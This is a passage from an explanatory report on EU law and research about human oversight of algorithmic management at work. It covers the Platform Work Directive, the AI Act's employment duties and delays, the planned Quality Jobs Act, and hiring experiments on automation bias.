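The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive deals with these problems more directly. Its best-known rule presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms protect genuinely self-employed people too.

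| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending or closing an account | Software may decide alone under one of the exceptions | A human must decide |
| Software that only supports a human decision | Outside the rule if the human part is real | The rules on transparency and review apply |
| Review of a decision | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | On request, with an answer within two weeks |
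| Workers' representatives | No role | Take part in an evaluation at least every two years |

Under the directive, platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use and what these systems take into account. They must also give written reasons for restricting, suspending or closing an account, no later than the day the decision takes effect. Because these rules also cover software that only supports a decision, they close most of the gap that Metikoš criticised. The driver whom Uber interviewed would have a right to reasons.

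The directive also bans some uses of data altogether. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or collect data while a worker is not working or offering to work. They also may not use data to predict whether someone will join a union.

The people who oversee the systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. This goes further than California's SB 947, which does not protect Marcus if his employer dislikes his conclusions.

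The regular evaluation can find problems that a review of one driver would miss. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe a 2020 ruling in Bologna against the food delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. Someone checking a single rider's record would have found the absences correctly counted, because the unfairness was in the rule. The riders' representatives were well placed to notice it.

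EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had introduced parts of it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted Germany and Denmark among eight countries that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

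The delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, and a driver cannot rely on it against a private company until national law puts it into effect. A driver in Tallinn is now covered by the stronger rules as well as the GDPR, while a driver in Berlin still has only the GDPR, with its exceptions.

### The case for automation

Platforms have good reasons to automate much of this. A person could not match thousands of cars and passengers every minute. Fraud takes money from passengers and honest drivers, and software can spot patterns across hundreds of trips that no supervisor would notice.

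Passenger safety is the hardest case for the directive. Suppose a passenger reports at two in the morning that her driver seems drunk. Software could block his account within a second, while a human might take ten minutes to reach the report, and the driver might pick up another passenger in the meantime. The directive makes no exception for temporary suspensions, so a platform would need staff on duty all night. This cost seems reasonable for a large platform, but a small one in a single city may struggle to afford it.

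This argument is much weaker for low ratings or a suspicious detour, where little is likely to go wrong during the hour a review takes. Mistakes also seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey relies on workers' own accounts from one American state, so it doesn't give an error rate for Europe, but it suggests that a good review before the block would have spared many people a loss of income.

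### Five conditions for real review

The rulings and the directive suggest five things to check. The Amsterdam court wanted to know what the reviewers knew about the job and whether they had heard from the drivers, which concerns *competence* and *information*. The EU guidelines add the *authority* to change the decision. The directive protects overseers from reprisals, which supports their *independence*, and requires enough staff to give them *time*.

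Marek is an invented driver in Tallinn. On a Friday evening, his platform's software flags three trips, each more than three kilometres longer than the recommended route, and gives him a fraud score of 91 out of 100. The case goes to Liis, who has 110 cases to review in an eight-hour shift.

| Condition | Question | Marek's case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the reviewer see more than the software did, including the driver's side? | Liis sees the score and the map, but has not heard from Marek |
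| Time | Can the reviewer look into the case? | She has a little over four minutes |
| Competence | Does the reviewer understand the flag and the work? | She knows the usual frauds, but not how often a score of 91 is wrong |
| Authority | Can the reviewer clear the driver as easily as block him? | Blocking takes one click; clearing him needs her team leader's approval |
| Independence | Can the reviewer disagree without suffering for it? | Her bonus depends on how many frauds she confirms |

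Liis's review fails all five conditions, even though she looks at every case and the platform can truthfully say that a human made the decision. It is also poor work for her, since she spends the day confirming conclusions she has no way to question.

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. An extra hour does not help if Liis cannot clear Marek, and the power to clear him is of little use if she never learns why he took a longer route. Suppose the platform gives her 25 minutes and a telephone, and she can decide either way without affecting her pay. Marek tells her that a bridge was closed, and the city's website confirms it. If she costs the platform €24 an hour, the 25-minute review costs €10, probably much less than Marek would lose from a blocked weekend.

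The Amsterdam court required less than this, so a platform could satisfy the court and still fail the test. The court accepted the interview with Uber's fourth driver without establishing how much time the interviewer had or whether they were free to let the driver stay.

Even a platform that passes should check the results, because a reviewer with plenty of time and authority may still trust the score too much. The platform could give a sample of Liis's cases to a colleague who sees the trips and hears from the drivers but does not see the scores. If the colleague clears 20 out of 100 drivers and Liis cleared only two, then the score, or the way the platform has set up her job, probably determines most of her decisions.

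## Oversight duties for ordinary employers in the EU

The Platform Work Directive covers only platform work, so Marek would lose its protection if he gave up the app and drove a bus for a transport company. For ordinary employers, the main EU rules on human oversight are in the AI Act of 2024. The Act turns part of the 2019 guidelines into binding law, but most of its duties for employers don't start until December 2027.

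### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Recital 27 of the Act cites the expert group's guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles. (Recitals explain a law but impose no duties.) The principle of human agency and oversight describes AI as a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and personal autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control.

In the binding text, Article 14, oversight instead aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This aim is narrower than self-determination but easier for an authority to check. As OnLabor explains, the Act follows the EU's approach to product safety, so the maker of a system must meet the requirements before selling it, much as a toy manufacturer does. This works well for defects an engineer can find in the product, but less well for harm that depends on how an employer uses it.

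The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and point 4 of Annex III lists those used in employment. One group covers recruitment, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The other covers people already at work, and includes systems for decisions on terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. These systems are classed as high-risk because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*, they can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

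### A promotion ranking, from vendor to employee

Sofia is a fictional technician at a lift-installation company in Porto with 900 employees. Forty technicians are eligible for six team leader posts. The company buys software trained on past promotions, which scores each technician out of 100. Sofia comes 17th.

Among other things, the software counts the installations a technician completed in the past 24 months. Sofia completed 9, and the colleague in sixth place completed 12. But she was on parental leave for seven of those months, so she completed 9 in 17 months, or 0.53 a month, compared with his 12 in 24, or 0.50 a month.

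The software is clearly on the list, since it evaluates technicians and helps to decide promotions. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The wording of Article 14, which activeMind.legal reproduces, turns oversight into things the overseer must be able to do:

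- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure

At the lift company, the overseer is Tomás from HR. He can override Sofia's score of 64, but he has no reason to if his screen shows only her name and score. He can see the problem if it also shows her installations next to her months at work. To address automation bias, the vendor might put a warning on the login page or have Tomás write his own shortlist before he sees the ranking. The second design looks much more useful, but the article does not specify which to use, and OnLabor notes that it is not yet clear how vendors should meet the oversight requirement.

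Nobody outside the vendor has to check any of this before the sale. Outside assessment of Annex III systems currently applies only to biometric ones, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the AI Act in July 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the provision with a short summary, lists the lift company's own duties. The company must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the system's input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This last duty may help Sofia most, because the company supplies the installation figures and should notice that they disadvantage people on leave. A breach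 of Article 26 can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Liis's review would probably fail the competence and authority requirements here. The word "support" might also cover time. But the article does not protect overseers from reprisals or require Tomás to speak to Sofia before he confirms her place in the ranking. The AI Act also does not forbid the company from promoting the top six automatically, although Article 22 of the GDPR probably does.

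Before using the software, the company must tell the technicians and their representatives that they will be subject to it. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. One email could probably do both. It would not have to mention that the software counts installations or explain how much they matter.

Article 86 gives people like Sofia a right to obtain from their employer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right also applies when a person took the final decision, so it closes the gap that Metikoš found in the Dutch ruling on Uber. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the vendor's role is to supply the information the employer needs to answer.

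The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Sofia can point to discrimination over parental leave. A colleague who lost points because someone mistyped his training record may find it harder to identify such a harm, though data protection law lets him have the record corrected. Article 86 also entitles Sofia only to an explanation, so if the company refuses to reconsider its decision, she will have to rely on discrimination law.

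### The ban on reading emotions

Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, even under human oversight, except for medical or safety reasons. If the vendor offered an extra module that used videos of team meetings to score each technician's confidence and irritation from their face and voice, the company could not make it lawful by having Tomás review every score.

The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices. Software that judges someone's mood from the wording of their emails therefore seems to fall outside the ban, though not outside the rules on monitoring performance. Fatigue does not count as an emotion, so a transport company may still use a camera that warns a drowsy bus driver.

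### What applies now and what applies later

The digital omnibus postponed most of the employment rules by 16 months:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4, as amended) | 27 July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Duties of vendors and employers for high-risk employment systems, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
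| High-risk systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This has some merit, because a duty that nobody could explain or enforce would not have helped Sofia much in August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only five countries that had fully notified their contact points for supervision by the summer of 2026: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

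The omnibus also weakened the rule on AI literacy. Previously, employers had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to support this knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. Until December 2027, this is the only training duty in the Act that covers Tomás.

The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so Sofia has formally had her right to an explanation since August. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. An employer could reasonably argue that the right has no effect until then, and no court has settled the point.

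The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. It covers a type and model of system, not each copy, so if the vendor lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can sell the same version to other companies in 2030 without it or them having to follow the high-risk rules. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and to describe later changes as minor. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change. A promotion model soon becomes outdated unless it is retrained, but retraining it on new data may or may not change its design.

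### Systems that escape the high-risk rules

The Act covers only AI, which it defines as systems that *infer* how to produce an output. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A European employer could therefore use such software to add up workers' minutes off task, as Amazon did on Staten Island, and select people for dismissal without using AI as the Act defines it.

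Aloisi and De Stefano consider this a serious gap. The GDPR still applies to such a tool, but they point out that an employer can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, which that law was not designed to prevent.

Even real AI may fall outside the high-risk list in Annex III, which covers task allocation only when it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Ana's rota program arguably uses neither, so the vendor could claim that it is not high-risk. That claim would fail if the program began giving fewer shifts to people who had called in sick. *AI recruitment*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also treats shift scheduling as an open question, though the uncertainty there is about the exemption for minor tasks.

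Under that exemption, in Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only a minor job, such as a narrow procedural task, polishing work a person has already finished, or preparatory work for an assessment. The vendor makes this judgement itself. It must register the system and document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see.

Lawyers disagree about how broad this exemption is. Ropes & Gray's *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted* tells clients that their HR tools are generally not high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take a broader view of that category. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system may be high-risk even if a manager formally decides, provided its output heavily influences who advances or how the employer evaluates people.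 McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor. In one Commission example, a job-matching tool does not qualify for the exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

The Commission's reading makes more sense, because otherwise rubber-stamping would be enough to escape the oversight rules. But the guidelines are still a draft and will not bind the courts. Sofia's case is easier, because the exemption in Article 6(3) does not cover any listed system that profiles people, and predicting who will make a good team leader is profiling. A program that only copies appraisal forms into a standard layout could probably qualify for the exemption.

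### Consultation and the quality of work

The AI Act gives workers and their representatives a right to be informed but not to be consulted. Recital 92 of the Act leaves consultation to existing EU and national law, including a directive from 2002. Under that directive, employers must inform and consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to bring substantial changes in work organisation. Countries can limit these duties to companies with at least 50 employees or sites with at least 20. Workers' influence therefore depends largely on national law. German works councils, for example, have much stronger rights. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence.

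Private employers are also exempt from a duty that applies to public authorities. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, explains that public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, as must companies that use one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The lift company does not have to make this assessment, but a city council that ranked its own technicians with the same software would, and it might well notice the problem with parental leave.

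No article of the AI Act addresses "meaningful work". Article 86 uses the word "meaningful", but only to describe explanations. The aim could return only through the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95, which may include elements of the EU's ethical guidelines. The lift company could comply fully with the Act while making its technicians' jobs much duller, for example by letting software plan every step of their day, with a competent overseer and a working stop button.

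The EU's much older framework directive on health and safety, from 1989, comes closer to addressing the quality of work. It requires employers to adapt work to the individual, to alleviate "monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". That description fits work directed by a warehouse headset well. But the directive's purpose is to protect health, so it would not help an employee whose job had become pointless without making them ill. It also leaves employers a lot of discretion.

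Countries may fill these gaps, because the AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. In November 2026 the Greek government put a bill before parliament with rules on AI in the labour market (Καμήλαλης, 2026, *Στη Βουλή το νομοσχέδιο για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*). If other countries do the same, protection will vary across the EU, which is one reason the Commission is planning its own rules.

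### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Commission was due to formally propose the Quality Jobs Act on 15 December 2026. As of 9 December, journalists had seen only leaked drafts, which the Commission could still change.

Members of the European Parliament called for rules on algorithmic management in November 2025. Parliament cannot propose such a law itself, so it has to ask the Commission for one. In March 2026 the EESC (2026), an advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups, issued an opinion on how AI could strengthen workers' rights and improve jobs. Before proposing a law on working conditions, the Commission must consult employers' organisations and unions twice, first on whether the EU should act and then on what the proposal should contain. It opened the second round in July 2026. By August the plan included a chapter on AI and algorithms in staff management,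 as well as rules on telework and the right to disconnect, according to money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026).

Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reports on a leaked draft that would ban algorithms from dismissing workers and let unions request a review of a flawed system, with compensation for harm. As in California, the ban's effect depends on how much a human must do before a dismissal no longer counts as the algorithm's. The union review could reach further than the ban because it covers the system rather than a single decision. For example, Sofia's union could challenge the 24-month count for everyone who has taken leave, even though nobody has lost a job over it.

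The drafts would also ban employers from using AI on brain data, such as headset readings of electrical activity, to assess workers' cognitive abilities or monitor their mental state. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three undated drafts seen by Politico, two of which contain safety exemptions, and a draft obtained by another outlet, Rapporteur. Under the Rapporteur draft, governments could allow such processing for "specific and duly justified purposes laid down in national law". Its examples are helping workers with disabilities and tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings. A crane operator's fatigue is a fair example of a safety risk, but focus is more doubtful, because an employer who records it for safety also learns who is working hard.

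The European Trade Union Confederation has called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work since 2022. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears the political climate will weaken the reform. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano propose a strong version, with risk assessments before and during use, independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and collective bargaining over the introduction and design of algorithmic systems. They would also keep employers responsible for software bought from vendors.

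BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, has long argued that existing law covers algorithmic management. The lift company, for instance, would have to check its promotion software against data protection law, the AI Act and discrimination law, and the Quality Jobs Act would add a fourth text. EU legislators accepted a similar argument in the omnibus, which describes the burden of complying with the AI Act as "heavier than expected". That burden is a good reason to use the same definitions and paperwork across all these laws, but a weaker reason to have no new act, since none of the existing texts gives workers a say over the targets in a program that is not AI.

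Even a strong proposal would take years to reach Sofia. Parliament and the national governments have to agree on the text. The drafts also give tasks to governments, which suggests a directive, and a directive would need national laws to put it into effect. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, the Quality Jobs Act would protect employees from about the end of 2031.

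## Hiring experiments: whether human reviewers correct AI

Tomás could overrule the promotion software that ranked Sofia 17th, but automation bias might lead him to accept its answer without checking. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) describes two forms of this bias. A recruiter makes an omission error by overlooking a strong applicant because the software did not flag her, and a commission error by inviting an applicant the software recommends even though his CV shows he lacks the required licence. An overseer also has to avoid the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

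Hiring is a good place to test whether human reviewers correct AI. Recruiters see a recommendation and can overrule it, and researchers can measure its influence by showing people similar CVs with and without it. Human review is also common in practice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

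### Choosing candidates with a biased AI

Wilson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for the next round. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate had a CV for a different occupation, which let the researchers spot participants who weren't paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student or heritage associations signalled their race.

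Each participant did the task four times, first without AI and then three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group, so the researchers measured how often White candidates were in the majority. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were:

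| AI's recommendations | Recommendations favouring White candidates (%) | Choices favouring White candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74 | 75 |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100 | 90 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26 | 25 |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0 | 9 |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs such as housekeeper, where the figures were 85 and 14 per cent with severely biased recommendations.

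Having a low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without AI. Participants who considered the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched American stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it ran against them. People may notice mainly the bias they expect, which is a problem because the bias can change. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 language models and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed across model generations.

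Because the four candidates were about equally good, a participant who followed the AI made no mistake in any single round, and the discrimination appears only across many rounds. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the results don't show that people would interview someone unsuitable on its advice. But employers often choose between nearly equal candidates, and a slight bias in the AI's recommendations can then decide who gets the job.

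Few of the participants were hiring specialists, and no real job depended on their choices. The researchers also had to drop about a third of the 2,300 rounds, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendation rates. The study used CVs written by AI, and Aylin Caliskan, its senior author, told the University of Washington (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

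### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Earlier, 528 members of the public had done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" for the sums or lend to. They knew each person's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they had chosen performed.

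A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had and warned that the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Neither AI had much influence on the professionals' choices. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

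This weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

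The payments complicate this result. The generic hiring model predicted performance correctly in 91 per cent of cases and the fair one in 85 per cent, although the researchers did not test either model on a separate set of people. A professional who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to accept discriminatory advice. The same conflict exists at work. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions were right.

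Several things could explain why the Washington participants followed the AI so much more closely. Their candidates were nearly equal, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker. The European applicants differed in visible ways, and the professionals had stated their own preferences before seeing any advice. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

### Evidence from real recruiters

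Data from a Danish company are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, Jobindex's recruiters search a database of CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, they have seen a list of recommended candidates before searching, which they can use or skip.

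Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women in the database were selected by the rate for men, so a score of 1 means parity. When recruiters used the AI's list, its top recommendations scored 0.71 and the people they contacted from it scored 0.79. The additional candidates recruiters then found through their own searches scored 0.88. Overall, the score was 0.85 when recruiters used the AI and 0.81 when they did not.

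The recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so the kind of vacancy may explain the gap between 0.85 and 0.81. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence, because the AI and the recruiters were picking for the same vacancies. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, which may explain some of their success. The company also doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study measures gender balance and not accuracy.

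*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites a field study with the opposite result. Across 15 service-sector firms, managers who overruled a hiring test more often tended to make worse hires. The review warns against concluding that less human discretion is always better. A manager who overrules a test to hire a friend is using discretion differently from a Jobindex recruiter who looks for people the software missed.

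### When review adds errors

Suppose a hotel chain uses AI to decide which of 1,000 applicants to interview, and 100 of its decisions are wrong. A recruiter reviews all 1,000 decisions. She corrects 30 of the wrong ones but also overturns 45 of the 900 right ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 115.

With yes-or-no decisions, every override either removes an error or adds one. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Nadia made 75 overrides and was right in 30, or 40 per cent. The same condition can be written as:

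AI's error rate × share of wrong decisions corrected > (1 − AI's error rate) × share of right decisions overturned

For Nadia, the left side is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so her review does harm. With a different AI, the same skill would give a different result:

| AI's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors Nadia corrects (30%) | Right decisions she overturns (5%) | Errors after review |
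|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 76 |

At these rates, she improves the results only if the AI gets more than about 143 decisions in 1,000 wrong. When the AI is more accurate, she has fewer errors to find and more chances to change a right decision to a wrong one. She may also check its decisions less carefully. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, because they were "falling asleep at the wheel".

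The sum weights all errors equally, but an employer doesn't have to. If Nadia's 30 corrections save good applicants from rejection and her 45 mistakes only give weaker ones an interview, the chain may consider the extra interviews worthwhile. It could get this result by letting her overturn rejections but not invitations.

In practice the chain won't know most of these numbers, because it can see how the people it hires perform but not how the applicants it rejects would have performed.

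### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most of the evidence contradicts the policies' main assumption. People tend to trust an algorithm's inaccurate advice and override its accurate advice. London police officers, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations does not reliably help, because explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green writes about governments but considers much of the analysis relevant elsewhere.

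This leads Green to a more serious objection, that a rule requiring oversight can make a flawed system acceptable because everyone assumes somebody will catch its mistakes. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get. When critics attacked the algorithm, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that humans review. Green would improve an untrustworthy algorithm or stop using it.

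Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who oversee the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, who had not chosen the system. The detective, like Amazon's area manager, was in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

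The argument is strongest against systems as bad as Detroit's. A hotel chain may have to choose between a mediocre AI and tired recruiters, and the right combination of the two could outperform either alone. Reviewers are also not always the only ones blamed. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The ruling does not decide whether Workday discriminated.

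Green also identifies a problem with judging oversight by how often people disagree with the system. Some official guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree too often. The hotel chain's lawyer might therefore advise Nadia to override more decisions. If only 40 per cent of those extra overrides are right, every ten will remove four errors and add six.

### Training, deciding first and checking the system

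Green accepts that training reviewers can reduce automation bias but cites evidence that it does not eliminate it. In the Washington experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened the CVs. Taking the test first seemed to make them choose candidates who defied the stereotypes about 13 per cent more often, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

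Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising, and Green says it can improve the results. Nadia could then treat a disagreement as a reason to read the CV again. But she would have to read every CV properly first, which would use up most of the time the chain bought the software to save. The chain could reserve this method for close cases.

Employers can also give the AI a smaller task. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) describes a tool for academic hiring that only suggests the order in which a committee reads the applications. The committee still reads all of them and makes every decision, so the tool cannot reject anyone. This works for about a hundred applications but would be expensive for ten thousand. The reviewers may also be most tired when they reach the last candidates.

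The chain could get some of the numbers it lacks by interviewing 50 randomly chosen rejected applicants and seeing how many are good enough to hire. It could also check whether Nadia's overrides help some groups more than others. Nobody can tell whether a reviewer is helping without a record of the risks and the outcomes that matter. In the hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the employer writes these down, including the later job performance of the people hired.

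Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify it in a written report and show by experiment that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the report. The less reliable the algorithm and the more judgement a decision needs, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. In the EU guidelines' terms, the proposal strengthens the human in command and relies less on the human in the loop.

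A private employer has no public to approve its report, so elected employee representatives could do it instead. But applicants don't elect them, and staff may not care much about bias against people who never join the company. Individual review is also still needed, because institutional oversight can't detect that one applicant's circumstances are unusual.

### If review does not improve accuracy

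The expert group treated human oversight as a way to preserve human choice. The Washington experiment casts doubt on whether it preserves even the overseer's own choice. Wilson and colleagues argue that biased recommendations limit reviewers' autonomy by influencing them in ways they cannot readily see. A participant who chose two White candidates and one Black candidate was free to choose otherwise, but the AI's bias largely predicted the choice.

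Applicants may still have reasons to want a human involved. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American jobseekers to make eight choices between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered. This table shows how much each feature raised the probability that a jobseeker chose a system:

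| Feature | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Jobseekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system's error rate was 10 or 30 per cent. If they had wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues consider this result consistent with people valuing the procedure partly for its own sake. But jobseekers may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals required no time or effort.

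Preferences alone do not justify a procedure that produces more errors, because those errors harm other applicants. Nadia overturned correct results for 45 people, some of whom lost an interview they deserved. Respect for their autonomy is a weak reason for that loss, especially since they had no say in the review either.

An appeal is a better form of oversight than a review of the file alone, because the applicant starts it and can add information. Suppose the AI rejects Emil because of a two-year gap in his CV, and Nadia reviews the file, sees the same gap, and agrees. If Emil can appeal, he can tell her that he spent those years running his uncle's guesthouse. She may still reject him, but she will have considered what he did in those years, and he will have a person to ask for reasons.

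Green objects that rights of this kind put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use them. The hotel chain could reduce that burden by putting the reason for the rejection and a link for replies in the same email.

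## Call centres: AI that advises workers and AI that scores them

A call-centre agent can deal with AI in every conversation, whereas an applicant like Emil may deal with a hiring system only once. Call centres also let researchers compare assistive AI and algorithmic management within a single job.

Rhian, a fictional call-centre agent, works for a broadband company in Cardiff. In the morning she answers written chats, and a tool suggests replies. In the afternoon she takes phone calls, and software scores every one.

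### Suggestions during a chat

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of such a tool. It took place at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and solved technical problems in chats of about 40 minutes.

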